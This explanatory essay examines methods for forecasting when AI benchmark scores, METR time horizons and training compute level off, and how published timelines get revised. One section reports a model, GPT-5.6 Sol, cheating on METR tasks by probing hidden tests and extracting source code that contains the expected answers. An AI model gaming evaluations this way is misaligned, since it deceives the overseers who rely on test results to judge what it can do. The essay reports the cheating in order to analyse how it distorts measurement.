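The first score on Tier 4 is uncertain. The Chinese technology site QbitAI gives about 5% for July 2025, while Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, or three problems out of 48. Starting from 6.3% instead of 5% makes the forecast date only a month later.

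Single problems matter more near the maximum score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of Epoch's 41 private problems. The line reaches 39 of 41 two and a half months earlier, and it never reaches 41 of 41 because a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

The Tier 4 forecast was late, but it was closer than some expert expectations. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, describes a feeling at the launch of the easier Tiers 1 to 3 that machines would not exceed 5% for years. They scored between 10% and 25% within months. The designers of Tier 4 thought that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

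### Changes between the scores

Drawing a line through two scores assumes that both came from the same test and the same kind of system. The 48% on Tier 4 came from Google's AI co-mathematician, which runs several lines of investigation in parallel and makes its agents review one another's work. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, which Epoch entered itself so that the developers never saw them. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% on its own. At the rate in the table, going from 19% to 48% would take almost five months.

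Epoch also changed the test conditions. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025 because they increasingly ran out. In January 2026 it found a fault in one problem's automatic grader and an error in another problem's wording. It regraded old answers to the first problem and reran the second on every model that had scored over 10%. It ran some models by hand, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which set a record of 31%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the usual software kept timing out. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the problem set with a corrected one.

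OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 private problems, but the results available so far do not suggest that this access explains its models' high scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

A forecaster who used GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% in January 2026 as the second score would have predicted that models would reach 97.6% in February 2027. By May 2026 the forecast had slipped to June 2027, but a model actually reached that score in September 2026. The log-odds of the score rose more than three times as fast after May as before, partly because the problems had changed.

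The ARC-AGI-2 scores also belong to different systems. Some come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and others from developers. A score's reported date can be later than the date a model could first reach it, because someone has to run the test and publish the result.

### Out-of-sample tests of sigmoid forecasts

Two examples are too few to establish a typical error. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each version to all the earlier groups. All six versions used an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

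The simplest version predicted scores directly from release dates, as in the two examples above. Its root-mean-square error on record-setting models was 12.5 percentage points. The best version fitted a straight line to a measure of general capability over time, then used an S-curve to convert capability into a benchmark score. Its error was 8.2 points. Replacing that measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. The worst version started from training compute and had an error of 19.7 points.

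Besides having lower error, the two-step method uses more data. Its S-curve relates scores to capability, so Pimpale and colleagues could fit it to all the models instead of only the few that set records.

A method can predict scores well and still give an inaccurate date for the end of growth, because the same error in points corresponds to more time when the score is near its maximum. At Tier 4's rate, a score near 50% rises by about 7 points a month, so an error of 9.5 points is about six weeks of progress. At the same rate, rising from 88% to 97.6%, almost the same number of points, takes six months.

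Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They expected 54% by January 2026 for models with a simple set of tools and 87% for systems tuned to get the best result. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also estimates the ceiling. It tests power laws and saturating exponentials, which level off but are not S-curves. With at least eight to ten observations, the median error was 2 to 3 points for predictions four to eight steps ahead in a series, though these steps do not translate directly into months. With only five observations, the largest error on one benchmark with a maximum score of 100 was 43 points for the power law and 210 points for the saturating exponential. The researchers also tried to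 estimate the highest possible score from the distribution of scores alone, but gave up because the estimate on every benchmark was the highest score seen so far.

The S-shape has some support. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares a sigmoid with a more flexible curve on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and finds them largely similar. But it plots scores against training compute, so predicting a date also requires a forecast of compute.

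### When the maximum is below 100%

A faulty question can make full marks impossible. Its wording or stored answer may be wrong, or the grader may reject a correct solution. On one misworded public problem in FrontierMath, several models correctly answered the question as written and got no credit.

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42% across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same.

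The effect on the forecast could be large. If all 19 faulty problems were private and no model could get credit for them, the real maximum on the old set was 29 out of 48, or 60%, and the co-mathematician's 23 correct answers were 79% of that maximum. For a score y with ceiling K, the log-odds are ln(y / (K − y)). Repeating the calculation with K = 60% predicts a score of 97.6% on the corrected set in November 2026, two months late instead of nine. This is an extreme case, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem.

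SWE-bench Verified has the same defect. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If models could not pass these tests by solving the problems, their maximum score would be about 84%, below Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87%. Scores may still exceed that limit, because a model can pass by remembering the exact solution that the tests accept, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

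The older benchmark MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how much a corrected ceiling can help. Lee puts its practical maximum at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Guessing gives 25%, so the score also has a floor. With floor g and ceiling K, the quantity that should follow a straight line is

ln((y − g) / (K − y))

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when the benchmark appeared in September 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. A logistic curve through these two scores predicts 97% for April 2025 if the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, and 92% if the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 93%. GPT-4.1, released that month, scored 90.2%. Lee reports that leading models have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024.

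A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling from the scores once they have nearly levelled off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a logistic curve to MMLU records and estimates a ceiling of 94%, close to the limit set by the faulty questions. Its estimate for GPQA Diamond is 92%. But for the programming test HumanEval, the best-fitting curve has an impossible ceiling of 104%. The paper compares curves only on the data it fitted them to. On MMLU, the logistic curve is 1.1 points better than a straight line on the Akaike information criterion, which is too little to choose between them.

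Running the same models repeatedly estimates the maximum score those models can reach, but better models can exceed it. Epoch AI found that 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath's easier tiers solved only one problem that no other run had solved. On Tier 4, all models together had solved 17 of the 48 problems when GPT-5.2 Pro set its record, but a few months later the co-mathematician solved 23.

### What a full score means

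Even if a benchmark has no flaws, correctly predicting when models will answer every question doesn't tell us when their capability will level off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Scores also can't distinguish between two models that can answer every question.

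An AI system can get a nearly full score on one mathematics test and still have much room to improve on a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To get credit, an AI system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. This score is not directly comparable with the Tier 4 result, because Tier 4 requires only a final answer. But a forecaster who took the end of growth on Tier 4 for the end of growth in mathematical ability would have overlooked the 66 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra did not solve.

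Some factors behind saturation have little to do with model ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) used a statistical model to distinguish saturated benchmarks from others and found that a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Designers also choose how hard to make a benchmark, so they partly determine when it will saturate.

### METR's task suite runs out

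METR's test suite can also run out of sufficiently hard tasks, although the time horizon itself has no maximum. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but very few took 16 hours or more. A progress report from METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

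Near the limit of an ordinary benchmark, models' scores bunch together, whereas METR's time horizon estimates spread out. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50% at a length where there are few or no tasks, so the estimated time horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

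GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, made the problem worse by cheating. In some tasks it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

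| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. The interval in the middle row extends past five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

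Scoring rules alone could therefore make the trend appear to flatten or steepen. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June would suggest that growth had stopped, while one of 270 hours would mean that the horizon had been doubling about once a month.

### How modelling choices bend the trend

Assumptions in the analysis, like cheating, can also cause such differences. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated its time horizons under other reasonable assumptions. Many of these hardly affected the results for older models but substantially changed the result for Opus 4.6, because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

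Failures on easy tasks are one source of error. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. In the note, changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to nine.

The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Using only the private tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from excluding public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and the author suspected the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

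The human times are also noisy. About 80% of individual attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates for tasks without timed attempts are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data are more likely to be too high than too low. To estimate the effect, the author added more noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The extrapolation lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40% under METR's usual kind of curve, but had no substantial effect on the horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

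The table shows how these choices affect the growth rate, with GPT-5's horizon fixed at 3 hours and the gap between the two models counted as six months.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 hours | 3 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise in task times | 5 hours 20 minutes | 7 months |

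The first row suggests a sharp acceleration, while the last is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported. METR did not conclude that the lowest value was right. Most alternatives stayed within its confidence interval, and its correction for noise is very uncertain. But an analyst who treats the published horizons as exact will find a bend that disappears under other reasonable calculations. METR's correction of a fitting mistake in March had a similar but smaller effect, lowering recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

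A test's upper limit can also hide growth. Suppose three successive models have true horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the test can show only that each is at least 16. Plotting all three at 16 hours produces a false plateau, and a logistic curve fitted to the points will have a ceiling near 16. Leaving the models out avoids this, but the series then ends before any real slowdown could appear. The analyst can instead treat each result as a lower bound and fit the curve using the probability that the horizon is at least 16 hours. This also avoids the false plateau, but the lower bounds cannot show whether growth beyond 16 hours is speeding up or slowing down.

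Only harder tasks can settle that, such as the much longer ones METR added in November 2026. Lee estimates that having one person complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would also have to find a programmer willing to spend a month on it. METR (2026) used only five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which is too few to place a model reliably on the old trend line.

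## End dates for the growth of training compute

Every training run uses money, electricity, chips and time. Analysts can estimate how much of each a developer could obtain, then calculate when continued growth in training compute would require more. As Hubbert did with American oil, they estimate the limit separately instead of inferring it from data on past growth.

### When a trend meets an outside limit

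For a quantity with doubling time d, the date when it reaches a limit is

date = now + d × log2(limit / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts (MW). The power needed to train a leading model has been more than doubling every year, according to an Epoch text on Longterm Wiki. If the capacity of the largest site doubles every 12 months, it will reach 10 gigawatts (GW) in early 2030 and 100 GW in mid-2033. The table also shows the dates for two other doubling times.

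| Limit | Doublings left | Doubling every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 3.4 | Spring 2029 | Early 2030 | Late 2030 |
| 100 GW | 6.7 | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2033 | Early 2035 |

A tenfold error in the limit moves the end date by only 3.3 doublings, so a rough estimate of the limit can still be useful. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the limit is. For a limit of 100 GW, a doubling time of 15 months instead of 9 delays the end date by more than three years, about as much as a tenfold higher limit does with a doubling time of 12 months.

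This method avoids estimating the ceiling from a slight bend in the data, which Jin and colleagues tried to do with transistor counts in graphics chips. But it gives only the date by which growth at the old pace must stop. Growth can stay exponential until it reaches the limit, or it can slow down years earlier because electricity becomes expensive. With a limit of 10 GW, the exponential in the table stops in early 2030. A logistic curve with the same limit and the same present growth rate reaches 5 GW in the summer of 2029 but doesn't reach 99% of the limit until 2035.

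If the limit is very distant, the method gives a safe but uninformative date. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extrapolates the growth of AI companies' workforces to July 2047, when OpenAI would have 32 billion employees. The trend must break before then, but the post's author sees no hard limit on hiring before 2033.

### Forecasts of the end of the 2018 trend

In May 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) gives their original estimate of the doubling time as 3.5 months, and later accounts give 3.4. Either figure means more than tenfold growth a year.

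Two months later, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford this growth in compute. He estimated that the largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. Compute was growing tenfold roughly every year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government, he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

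Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They compared the trend with the whole US economy and with the supply of AI chips, assuming that data centres received 35 million chips a year and used each for three years.

| Forecast | Limit | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | $20 billion | Spring 2022 to early 2023 |
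| Carey | $200 billion | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | US GDP, constant price of compute | June 2026 |
| Lohn and Musser | US GDP, compute per dollar doubling every two years | May 2027 |
| Lohn and Musser | Every AI chip in every data centre for three years | December 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser | Ten times as many chips | December 2026 |

Large changes in the assumptions moved Lohn and Musser's dates by only about a year because the trend was so fast. At 3.4 months per doubling, a supply of chips ten times as large lasts only 11 months longer.

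Both forecasts gave these dates as the latest possible. Carey wrote that the trend might stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less profitable than expected. He also doubted OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had told a congressional committee that the trend should continue for five years on existing hardware. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break well before 2026 and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train in 2020, while their trend line implied 20,000 for the largest model at that time. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for a day.

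The trend broke, but growth did not level off. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used roughly twice as much 31 months later. A 3.4-month doubling time would have meant nine doublings in that period. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knew of in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

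In 2020, the growth-rate test for a logistic curve would have given a badly wrong answer. A doubling time nine times as long as at the start implies that a series is at about 89% of its ceiling, but training compute doubled ten more times within about five years. Carey, and Lohn and Musser, correctly showed that growth of more than tenfold a year could not last, but they did not claim that compute was near a ceiling. Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms and less on scaling. However, developers kept scaling at a slower but still very high rate.

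The growth rate was also the weakest input to Carey's calculation. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning began. With that figure instead of 3.5 months, Carey's method puts a $20 billion experiment between late 2024 and late 2027, about three to five years later than he calculated. By comparison, raising the spending limit tenfold had moved his dates by less than a year and a half.

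### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be possible by 2030, rather than when growth would end. It considered the supply of power, chips and data, as well as a "latency wall", the minimum time that a training run's successive calculations take no matter how many chips share the work. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by then.

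The Decoder compares the step from GPT-4 to such a model with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a factor of about 10,000. Such a model would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute grew fourfold to fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach that level in 2029, so Epoch's estimate allows the trend to continue almost to the end of the decade.

Power and chips were the tightest limits. Epoch expected a power supply of 1 to 5 GW for a run at one site, or 2 to 45 GW for one spread over many sites. If power use starts at Colossus 2's 946 MW and doubles yearly, it passes 1 GW in late 2026, 5 GW in early 2029 and 45 GW in spring 2032. Training one model across distant sites could therefore delay the limit by years. In a later analysis, also on Longterm Wiki, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

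Compute would keep growing even at a power limit, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Better chips therefore added about a third more capacity each year. If power stopped growing and that improvement continued, capacity would double about every two and a half years.

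Developers can also train for longer. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Completing 2 × 10^29 operations in six months would take about 16 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. That is roughly Epoch's estimate of all AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Training for a year would halve the number needed. But extending runs from six months to a year can double training compute only once, and a run lasting several years might finish behind a rival that started later with better chips.

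*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes Epoch's extrapolation that the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. Epoch thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might lack the power.

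Growth towards such a limit can also be uneven. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Several larger sites should then bring the largest site's capacity back to trend around the end of that year. If this is right, a logistic curve fitted in the summer of 2027 could easily put the ceiling near Colossus 2's capacity. Building permits and satellite images would give a better forecast, although construction may fall behind schedule.

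### Chips and money in 2026

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to about nine. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives seven months for the period since 2022, which includes the 2023 surge.

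If this doubling of the doubling time had marked the inflection point of a logistic curve at the start of 2024, growth would have slowed to about 5% a year by the start of 2026. Instead, average growth stayed near 2.5-fold a year. The slowdown after 2023 therefore looks like a change from one growth rate to another. Epoch sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

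OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Their limit is then the world's total compute, which is itself growing. If a developer's compute grows by a factor g each year and the limit by a factor h, the wait in years is

wait = ln(limit / present level) / ln(g / h)

Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. At those rates, they would use about 80% of the supply within five years and all of it after 5.6 years. If the supply grew 2.5-fold a year instead, they would use all of it after 3.4 years, more than two years sooner. Other developers also need chips, so a slowdown would probably come earlier.

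As of November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Money could limit growth before the companies run out of chips to take from others. Epoch AI put AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would need savings or outside money to keep up their spending.

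Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, continuing to quadruple training compute each year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, even as computing gets cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of present US GDP. Epoch considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

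These figures give a strong reason to expect compute growth to slow around the end of the decade, but not to stop. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that current trends will continue to 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. A curve fitted to past compute can't predict when any of these would interrupt the trend.

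### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then in the long run

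growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The ratio λ/β is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of experimental compute, and it is lower when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates over that period. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, would then double the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

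The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are longer for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the remaining growth takes place after the slowdown. The horizon keeps growing exponentially after the slowdown, but at a lower rate, so the forecast has no ceiling.

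The main difficulty is that compute and horizons both grew steadily over the same years, so the record does not show how horizons change when compute growth slows. As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation within groups, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But returns seemed to fall at the top of the range. When they allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching the one-week horizon under a slowdown rose from two years to seven.

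The model also assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Research by AI systems could matter much more, but the model excludes the possibility that it speeds up progress without more compute. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence that horizon growth is not strictly proportional to compute growth.

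Later measurements have also changed the starting point. If Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, a working month of 160 hours was 3.3 doublings away. Even if the horizon doubled only every 14 months from then on, it would reach a working month in early 2030, three years before the date in the slowdown forecast. METR's measurements are unreliable at that length, but the comparison shows how quickly a delayed date can become outdated.

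### Missing figures for recent models

Leading developers no longer routinely disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. A chart of the largest known runs therefore stays flat after Grok 4 until someone discloses or estimates a larger one. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026, but the chart could not show whether such a run had taken place. An analyst who reads the flat chart as a lack of growth could mistake missing data for saturation.

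Lohn and Musser already faced this problem. Nvidia and Microsoft had not said how long they trained Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of 2021. Lohn and Musser instead used the developers' earlier estimate for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters. The estimate fell below the trend line, and they took this as a sign of slowing.

GPT-5 seemed to give stronger evidence of a plateau. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT generation was roughly 100 times larger than the last, a trend that would have put GPT-5's initial training at about 10^27 operations. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead.

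Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) gives another explanation. OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data, and applied it to a smaller model. A company can make that choice without having run out of chips or money. A curve fitted to the training compute of OpenAI's successive GPT models would have bent downward in 2025, even though the company's total computing capacity rose that year from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million.

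Total compute and compute per training run can grow at different rates because developers also use chips for experiments and for answering users' requests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. If a developer's largest training run uses a tenth of its compute, the developer can make the run grow faster than the total by raising that share, but the share can rise at most tenfold. If total compute quadruples every year and the largest run's share falls by half, the run is six months behind where it would have been with a constant share.

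Demand from users may reduce the share of compute that goes to training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A developer short of chips might postpone a large training run to serve paying customers. If the compute used in training runs levelled off while total compute kept growing, that would suggest developers had shifted chips to serving users. If total compute levelled off too, that would be better evidence of an outside limit.

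Even the totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At fourfold growth a year, going from the lower figure to the higher one takes about eight months, so this uncertainty could hide the beginning of a slowdown.

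## How revised forecasts should be reported

A forecast date can move because AI progress has sped up or slowed down, or because the forecasters have corrected old data, rebuilt their model or begun to forecast something slightly different. Readers who see only the new date cannot tell which. Luo's predictive monitoring of COVID-19 had the same ambiguity. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a good case for studying the problem because it has publicly revised its dates several times and given reasons. It forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not when growth will level off, but forecasts of levelling off can change for the same reasons.

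### The AI Futures Project's dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to program without human help and becomes superintelligent in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because the distribution of possible dates has a long right tail. Eli Lifland, one of the group, had a median of 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The group's model gave December 2028, but he had added time for mistakes in the model that he could not identify.

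The group replaced that model on 31 December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model, in significant part because the group now expected smaller speedups of AI research before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. The Japanese trade journalist 一色 (2026) reported about four years in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* and attributed the delay to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and scarce chips, which was not the reason the group had stressed. Both articles were comparing the two models. Kokotajlo's own forecast moved much less. He wrote that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030.

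In January, the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). To reduce confusion, its website also began to show the model with Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's. Visitors therefore saw a different date first, even if neither man had changed his forecast.

The table shows the four revisions. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Superhuman AI researchers are AIs that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

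| Revision | Milestone | Change in the date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Model's date 3 to 5 years later | Smaller early speedups of AI research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | New METR data and a shorter doubling time; for Kokotajlo, also a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Two new forecasting methods |
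| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: by the end of 2028 to 2027; Lifland: about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

After the April revision, a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the authors' dates now fell between their original dates and those from December. But the rows do not form a single series, because the milestone changes in November and the first row describes a model rather than a person.

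The most dramatic revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's report to mean that AI use had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then extrapolated from the new figure in several ways. The old model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the 1.7, gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gave mid-2028. The group reached no firm conclusion about why its model had failed, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

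### Four causes of a revision

A forecast can change because new observations arrive, as with METR's report on Anthropic, or because someone revises old ones, though most readers assume that new observations explain a revision. METR first put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, then raised it by 11% to 320 minutes after enlarging its task suite in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon rose by 56%, from 137 minutes to 214. Between the two models' releases, which were 109 days apart, the horizon doubled every 101 days on the old values and every 188 days on the new ones, although neither model had changed. A forecaster who compared these two doubling times would find that the second was nearly twice the first, which is the sign of an inflection point on a logistic curve.

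In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which changed the recent values again. In November, according to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks to the suite, so forecasters cannot simply append horizons from the new suite to the older series.

A changed model can move the forecast date without any new data, as happened in December 2025. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the AI Futures Model parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, one of 33, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That is a larger shift than any the group has published.

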